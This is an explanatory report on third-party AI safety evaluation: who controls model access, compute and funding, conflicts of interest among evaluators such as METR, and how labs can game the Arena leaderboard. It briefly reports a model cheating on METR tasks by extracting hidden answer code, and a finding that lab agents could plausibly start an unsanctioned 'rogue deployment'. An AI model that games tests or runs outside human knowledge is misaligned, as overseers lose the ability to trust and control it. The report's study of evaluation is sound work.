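# Who Controls the Infrastructure for Third-Party AI Evaluation

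## What does an outside test of an AI model depend on?

In a third-party evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer tests the model or the developer's safety practices. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are known in the field as labs. Most outside safety testing concerns severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A test might check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that labs use the results to show governments and the public that a model is safe enough to release. Regulators have begun to rely on such tests too. *Embedded Assessments for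 Frontier AI* (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois statute, both of which provide for outside assessment.

Labs also test their own models. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, described it in 2025, an internal team checks whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outsiders can review or re-run that work, test the same claims with their own methods, or lend the lab expertise it lacks. An outsider who only lends expertise is in effect extra staff for the internal assessment, so the label "third-party" covers people with very different degrees of independence from the lab. The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal testing and does not replace it. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening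 AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, argued for using outsiders because, under the standard practice, "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

A company that buys a model has a narrower concern, which is whether the product works in its own setting. One office may use a model to draft emails while another uses the same model to screen job applicants, where far more is at stake. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that these customers rarely have the information they need from the developer to test properly.

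### From the agreement to the published report

For a pre-release safety test, a lab either invites an outside evaluator or commissions and pays one. In both cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the lab controls the terms. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement before testing begins. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which define confidential information broadly. The definition covers the outputs of unreleased models, the terms of the agreement, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using those models, so the evaluator's findings are confidential by default.

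The parties agree on compensation at the same point. OpenAI offers it to all its assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and never makes it conditional on the result. Some assessors decline. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks unaided, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but labs give it access and tokens, the units of text they use to measure and bill model use.

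Evaluators do much of the design work before the model arrives, because the time for testing is short. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes its routine. Staff write, review and approve the experiments in advance, along with a draft report that sets out the scoring method and the kind of headline statement to expect. Evaluators must also choose their test questions. Public question sets cost little and allow comparison with earlier results, but a model may have been trained on some of the questions and so score higher than it would on unseen ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the national institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends private questions or answers to reduce that risk. SecureBio keeps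 one set of tasks that no outsider sees and compares a model's performance on it with performance on its other tasks. It gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train towards particular items. Test questions are the resource that evaluators most often own, but they sometimes rely on the developer for these too. When AISI tried to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided.

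Only the lab can supply an unreleased model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the internals and retrain the model. Evaluators also want a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims.

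Labs have reasons to limit access. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat the safeguards, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms. But they found that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run automated tests, but not much else. AISI estimates that automated tests take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while full testing by human experts can take several weeks.

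The evaluator then connects the model to software that poses the tasks, gives the model tools, tracks its progress and scores the result. The part that surrounds the model and lets it act is called the harness. AISI wrote Inspect, a widely available open-source package for running evaluations, which METR also uses. At this step, labs also advise on how to test their own models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's own coding agent, and says that OpenAI sends them guidance on how to get a model's best performance. This has a sound technical reason, since a poor harness can make a capable model look weak.

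Computing power matters for the same reason. The lab normally hosts an unreleased model on machines it controls, and often supplies the tokens too. OpenAI reports that in one AISI test of hacking skill, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. Whoever sets the budget can therefore make a model look safer than it is by setting it too low, even if the test questions stay the same.

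Some tests require people. Biologists and security specialists probe the model by hand, which is called red-teaming when the aim is to make it misbehave. Volunteers attempt tasks with and without the model's help so that evaluators can measure the difference. Evaluators usually recruit these people themselves, though labs also hire experts directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few people have both skill in testing models and deep knowledge of a particular risk.

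Interpreting the results takes judgement, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

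Finally, an outside test depends on how its results are reported. The lab usually prints a summary in its system card, the document it publishes with a new model, and the evaluator may publish a fuller account. OpenAI reviews publications from these assessments for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and must approve them. METR had an informal understanding that the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report would cover only confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. SecureBio lets a developer mark business secrets for removal but gives it no authority to hide unfavourable findings. The strength of such a rule depends on the contract in which the lab accepts it.

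### Design authority and infrastructure authority

An evaluation's infrastructure is what it needs to run and continue: model access, computing power, test sets, software, skilled people, money and agreements. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and how to read the results. Infrastructure authority is the power to grant, limit or withdraw the resources the evaluation needs.

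An evaluator can easily control the questions in a test without controlling its access to the model. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark for African languages called Uhura and used it to test OpenAI and Anthropic models. It reached the models through the companies' commercial interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI that it had no documented right to renew. It could not look inside the models and had no assurance that it could ask the next version the same questions.

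Authority over a test's design comes in degrees. Adan and colleagues distinguish setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm and which metrics apply, from contributing tasks or translations under someone else's rules. In joint exercises of national AI institutes, some members ran tests that others had designed, which is the reverse of Masakhane's position.

Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two, which controlled both design and infrastructure, were rated highly independent. No project that controlled only the design was rated above partial. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues concede that the link between controlling infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The ratings also depend on what counts as control.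 They treat a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider may withdraw them.

### Three conditions of independence

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its methods, reach and publish its findings, and continue its work afterwards without undue influence from the company it tests. Adan and colleagues extend this to undue influence from whoever provides the infrastructure, which may be a different company. In their account, an independent evaluator must be free to form and publish its judgements, be able in practice to run and repeat a test, and have the means to continue over time.

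An evaluator with expert staff, good software and years of secure funding may still work under a contract that lets the lab veto its conclusions. Such a contract undermines the evaluator's judgement even if the lab never uses the veto.

Outsiders may be free to criticise a lab's test but unable to run it themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI reasoned that few organisations outside the major labs had the infrastructure to repeat this, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. Their comments led to changes in the procedure. But a reviewer who can't repeat the test has to rely on the lab's measurements, even if the reviewer is outspoken and well funded.

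Charitable funding tends not to guarantee that an evaluator can keep testing. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, ran its own speech-recognition benchmarking on processors paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, and kept control of the design, the data and publication. But Adan and colleagues found no documented computing access beyond the project. Such a gap would be serious for an evaluator of frontier models, because each new release makes the previous results out of date. Philanthropic support for independent assessments is unpredictable and insufficient, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

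### Four routes of influence

A lab, or an investor with a stake in one, can influence an evaluator through ownership, payment, access or personal ties. Each of these is a conflict of interest because it gives the evaluator a reason to favour one result, but its existence does not prove that it changed a finding.

A parent company or large shareholder can influence an evaluator's work without commenting on any particular report, because it can appoint managers, set priorities and close a line of work. SecureBio prevents this by refusing to give AI developers any organisational or financial control over its research.

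Payment includes fees, grants, free credits and the prospect of future business. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them. A promise like OpenAI's that no fee depends on the result removes the most direct form of this conflict, but evaluators still have an interest in being hired again.

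Access can influence evaluators in the same way as payment, even when no money is involved. Researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them access to the next model, a point Adan and colleagues draw from earlier work on academic dependence on the technology industry. METR shows why payment and access should be considered separately, because it refuses compensation but still cannot test a model before release unless the lab grants it access.

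Personal ties include past or hoped-for jobs at a lab, shares in one, and close working relationships with its staff. Several of Uhura's co-authors, for example, were affiliated with a model provider. The field has so few qualified people that such ties are hard to avoid altogether, so evaluators usually disclose them or keep the person concerned off the evaluation. AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators wrote, covers recusal, pay and model access.

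## How few organisations test frontier models for safety, and who pays them?

Labs run most of the tests that appear in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, linked every evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outside organisations, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in the cards of different labs, and some of them receive money from labs whose models they help to test.

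A small group of charities, companies and governments funds these outside evaluations. The study found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. If four funders supply 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a field's money, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Four equal funders would give 0.25, the lowest value possible with four, and a single funder would give 1.

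Chance alone can produce some concentration, especially when there are few grants. If the four funders made ten grants of equal size, split four, three, two and one, the index would be 0.30. That would be unremarkable, because assigning ten grants to the four funders at random would give an average index of about 0.33. With 1,000 grants, random assignment would almost always give an index very close to 0.25, so chance could not explain 0.30. A significant result therefore means that chance is a poor explanation for the pattern. It does not show that the funders coordinate or have swayed any finding, since perhaps only a handful of donors care about the subject.

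Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving has provided about $336 million for AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all the funding it could track. A share of that size would by itself add between 0.09 and 0.16 to the index. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed about $32 million a year in other grants, which left funding more concentrated. Coefficient Giving has argued that the field needs more funders. These figures cover safety research in general, and Coefficient Giving's share of the money for evaluators may be different.

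The ICML map shows only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, as the study acknowledges. METR sorts information, including details of its funding and its relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). A map built from system cards can also miss outside work reported elsewhere, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The 68% is a count, so a quick run of a public question set weighs as much as several weeks of expert testing.

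Outside testing is more common where it does not require a lab's permission. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers effects on areas such as bias, privacy, labour and the environment, drew on 248 third-party sources and 186 release reports from developers. It found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. Researchers can study many of these effects using released models and public information. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release requires the lab's consent, which is probably one reason so few organisations do it.

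### METR's donors and its rules on lab money

METR is a nonprofit that split from another, the Alignment Research Center, in late 2023. It calls its grant from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, its first institutional-scale funding. That initiative's donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported around $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months, for work including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, and tests of the systems that monitor AI models.

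METR also receives public money. Britain's AISI, which tests some of the same models itself, helps fund METR. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR describes this contract as a small part of its income.

METR's refusal of lab money extends to donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. This closes a gap, because lab employees often own shares in their employer. But the rule as worded does not mention outside investors in the labs, who may have just as much at stake.

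METR describes the free tokens it gets from labs as significant. It needs some of them to test the supplying lab's own models, but it also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, for which it would otherwise have to buy tokens. The tokens used for this general work amount to a donation in kind, which the labs could stop giving.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew this would trust the assessment materially less. The test is demanding as written, but METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

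### Evaluators with fees, products or investors

SecureBio and METR are both nonprofits, and SecureBio lets some of the companies it tests cover its costs. Anthropic works with both. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic, the company being tested, wrote it and picked the evaluators.

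Apollo Research tests models and also sells a monitoring product, so a lab whose models it tests may also be a customer or sales prospect. A promise that evaluation fees do not depend on the result would not change that commercial relationship.

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how models behave, helped write the field's rules. Its employee Conrad Stosz is the first author of AEF-1. Consulting can blur the line between insider and outsider. One researcher advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.

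An evaluator may also have ties to a rival of the company it tests. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out the overlap in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, but notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake. If it does, one of Goodfire's owners could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that an evaluator will be too lenient.

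### What AEF-1 asks about conflicts

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. AEF-1 bars the tested company from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It does not expressly bar control by one of that company's competitors, but it requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake. Goodfire could therefore meet this part of the standard by disclosing Anthropic's investment, if Anthropic still holds it.

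Medicine has stricter rules for such cases. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant when they write clinical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

Evaluators following AEF-1 also state whether anyone working on the evaluation is simultaneously employed by the tested company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman observes that an evaluator could truthfully answer no a month after leaving the company, or while waiting for a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's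 AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. In an assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.

The two cases differ in that Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so readers could learn of the conflict even though the employment question did not reveal it. AEF-1 generally requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly, which allows an honest evaluator to report a recent job or a pending offer. But the evaluator must decide what counts as a conflict, and a specific question about the past four years would leave less room for that judgement.

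### Government institutes and their joint tests

Two government institutes test frontier models with public money. AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. They don't depend on fees from labs to pay their staff, but they need labs to let them test models before release.

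Public funding does not ensure that evaluators can verify a model's safeguards or that companies listen to them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI could not properly verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* in Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer adds that companies have no obligation to listen to their evaluators.

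*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, classes AISI as a "second party" rather than a third party, along with OpenAI's own network of red-teamers. It uses "third party" for a much wider group, including any user, journalist or researcher who reports a flaw. By that definition, METR's pre-release tests would probably be second-party work too, since they also depend on a lab's cooperation.

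A ministry that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not want to embarrass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) asks that auditors be free from political as well as commercial influence, a condition a government department would find hard to meet.

Money and model access also divide the institutes. Adan and colleagues examined the documented roles of ten national institutes in the three joint testing exercises that their international network had published. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Most members come from high-income countries, so the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, ran tests that others had designed.

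Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from annotating data to designing tasks. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools covering fraud, phishing and impersonation. They also translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, including the main testing and analysis. The report lists Kenyan staff as co-authors, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

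Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove Kenya was unable to run them. Published reports may leave out some of the work, and an institute may choose to let a partner handle the computing. But writing tasks for someone else's test doesn't show that an institute could check the result alone. A finding with ten institutes' names on it may be based on model runs by only a few of them.

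### The charge that evaluators and labs are too close

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for each frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not play that role. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority. In Gyges's view, METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

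In a report that Gyges quotes, METR itself disclosed "strong social ties" between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks this understates the problem, arguing that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that such ties between the managers of the two firms would matter too.

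The financial part of the argument is less direct. Gyges says that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but reports that it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

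If the RAND money was part of the $71 million, it made up about a seventh of the total. Losing that much would hurt METR, but it could probably survive. A donor who owns part of Anthropic and funds research on AI risk has a financial reason to want a mild report and a philanthropic reason to want a tough one. The link counts as a conflict of interest because readers can't tell which reason is stronger.

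Gyges argues that even a perfectly independent METR would struggle to keep track of what Anthropic does, because METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands. New funding may help, but finding and training people takes time.

Bak-Coleman describes a similar pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another organisation in the group, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that then funded the companies' environmental inspectors. The comparison is a fair test of public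 trust but weak evidence of influence, because links through jobs and grants can't show that anyone softened a finding.

Shared beliefs may do more damage than shared offices, because people rarely think to disclose them. If evaluators all learned from the same colleagues and worry about the same dangers, they are likely to make the same mistakes. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20%, and three reassuring reports would be little better evidence than one.

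Kalkar and colleagues warn of industry capture and "ideological capture" of independent evaluation. They argue that current proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect harm from everyday uses of AI, such as hiring. They would therefore stop verification bodies from deciding for themselves which risks call for regulation. Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, which could gain business if evaluations covered more kinds of risk, so they too have an interest in the question, though that does not make their criticism wrong.

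Other critics think evaluators are not worried enough. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on an online forum, argues that evaluators assume labs may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. That leaves the public to prove danger, when the post argues that labs should have to prove safety. This criticism is about the purpose of the tests, so it could apply even to an evaluator with no friends or donors in the industry. A commenter on the post objects that evaluators' work was often instrumental in getting AI regulations passed, so testing has not simply replaced regulation.

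*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, offers some support for both sides. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which suggests how closely the evaluators work together. But they also include academics, an insurer and UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing company, and the recommendations would bind the evaluators themselves. The paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and for cooling-off periods when people move between industry and audit roles in either direction.

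### How strong are the replies?

METR can answer that it disclosed the ties its critics complain about, and Gyges praises its candour. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't tell them by how much, and the tie remains. A reader who learns that some METR staff have friends at AI companies still can't tell whether those staff worked on the relevant conclusion, unless METR also says who they are and what they did. METR's conflict test calls for this kind of detail, at least internally.

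METR's refusal of payment is a stronger reply, because it removes the most obvious reason to please a client. METR's free tokens weaken this reply somewhat, and its need for access weakens it more. Part of Gyges's complaint is really about how Amodei described METR. METR had warned readers not to mistake its GPT-5.6 Sol test for formal oversight.

The best evidence that labs have not captured METR is that it has published findings unfavourable to them. Its Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. METR's staff also helped test the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor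 their AI agents, and the tests found new weaknesses.

Still, published criticism can't show what an evaluator left out. These findings count against the charge that METR shields the labs, but they do little to answer the charge of monoculture, because they agree with what people in AI safety already feared. A finding that embarrassed METR's donors, or showed that one of the field's common worries was exaggerated, would be better evidence against monoculture.

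The last reply is that qualified people are hard to find elsewhere. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) states that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR has to judge increasingly complex safety arguments, so it needs people who follow the latest research and might otherwise work at a lab. METR competes with the labs to hire them, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries that match those at top labs. These salaries contradict Gyges's picture of evaluators on "non-profit salaries" and should make a lab's job offer somewhat less tempting, though labs can also offer shares.

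The Fortune article also says that technical talent is not lacking, and it names METR among the organisations that have it. Even if talent is scarce, that justifies only some of the current practice. METR has about 35 employees, so a strict cooling-off period, which would remove a few hard-to-replace specialists from every assessment of their former employer, could leave nobody able to do the work. But METR could disclose its specialists' previous jobs, consulting work and current job talks without losing any staff.

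## Can a leaderboard stay neutral when the ranked companies are its customers?

METR can refuse the labs' money because donors support it. Arena, which runs the best-known public ranking of AI models, sells services to some of the labs it ranks. Its main leaderboard measures which answers people prefer, not whether models pose severe risks. But The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena positions when they launch models. They therefore have good reason to care about their rank.

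A visitor to Arena's website types a question and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each of these comparisons a battle. Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players and video gamers. It gives each model a positive number, π, for its strength, and sets the chance that model A beats model B at

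π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

A model with a strength of 3 should win three-quarters of its battles against a model with a strength of 1. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores, on a scale where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in strength. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided a chain of comparisons with other models links them. It also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and that the kinds of questions stay roughly the same.

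### From university project to $3.1 billion company

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, founded the company with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the software company Databricks. They incorporated it in April 2025, and it traded as LMArena before shortening its name. In May 2025 it raised $100 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *LMArena Secures $100M in Seed Funding* (2025). At about this time, Arena admitted that it had not fully worked out its business model, but it knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to speed up their development.

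In September 2025, LMArena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. According to the launch announcement, it offers labs, other businesses and developers detailed analysis of how LMArena's users respond to their models, with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. Customers pay for what they use, and Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, says the bill grows with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts. Nonprofits and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can get flexible prices. A January 2026 company release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations LMArena works with.

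Arena's annualized revenue rose from $30 million by December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Between those dates, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised a further $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. That month Arena also released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use, so it now ranks its customers on something closer to safety.

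Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Investors in rival labs would want different models to come first, so these ties don't favour any one lab. But they might favour big labs over small ones, and so might the company's revenue. Sacra infers from the revenue's rapid growth that the early income came from a few large customers. Losing one would hurt the company, particularly as customers who pay by use can stop buying when they like.

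Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as data-labelling firms such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply the human feedback that labs use to refine their models. (Scale launched its own voting leaderboard in September 2025.) Arena's customers are therefore buying help to improve their models as well as a measurement of them. That measurement is less useful if the models mainly get better at winning Arena votes.

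### Private tests and unequal data

The most detailed criticism of Arena predates its paid service. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled live battles from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models that labs were testing under code names. They inferred who owned these models by asking each one who had made it, a method they acknowledge is approximate.

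A lab could test many versions of a model on Arena, see the scores privately and publish only the version it preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. Meta then released one model publicly, and it entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

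That entry also caused a dispute because the model was a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please human voters, and it differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version and promised to tighten its rules.

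Labs also collect data from Arena. A lab that hosts its own model can see every question users send to it, whereas developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Labs get more data when their models appear more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while models from Reka, a small start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

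To find out how much this data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
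|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while performance on general knowledge fell slightly. Repeated questions may partly explain this. Of the questions users asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Arena had also stopped, or almost stopped, showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models included only 47. Retirement affected nearly 90% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions, but the mix of questions changes. The share in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed how the others ranked.

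Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a lab with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing one of Cohere's models appeared less often than they expected. Cohere stood to gain from the criticism, but much of the evidence consists of counts and experiments that Arena was well placed to dispute.

### How much can a lab gain by choosing its best score?

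Suppose a lab tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each score contains some random error because it depends on which people voted and what they asked. If the standard error is 10 points, about two-thirds of the scores will fall within 10 points of the true level. The highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard errors too high, so a lab that publishes only that score can expect to gain about 20 points without having improved anything. Testing two variants would add about 6 points and testing ten would add about 15, so the first few tests help most.

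Cohere tried the smallest version of this on Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

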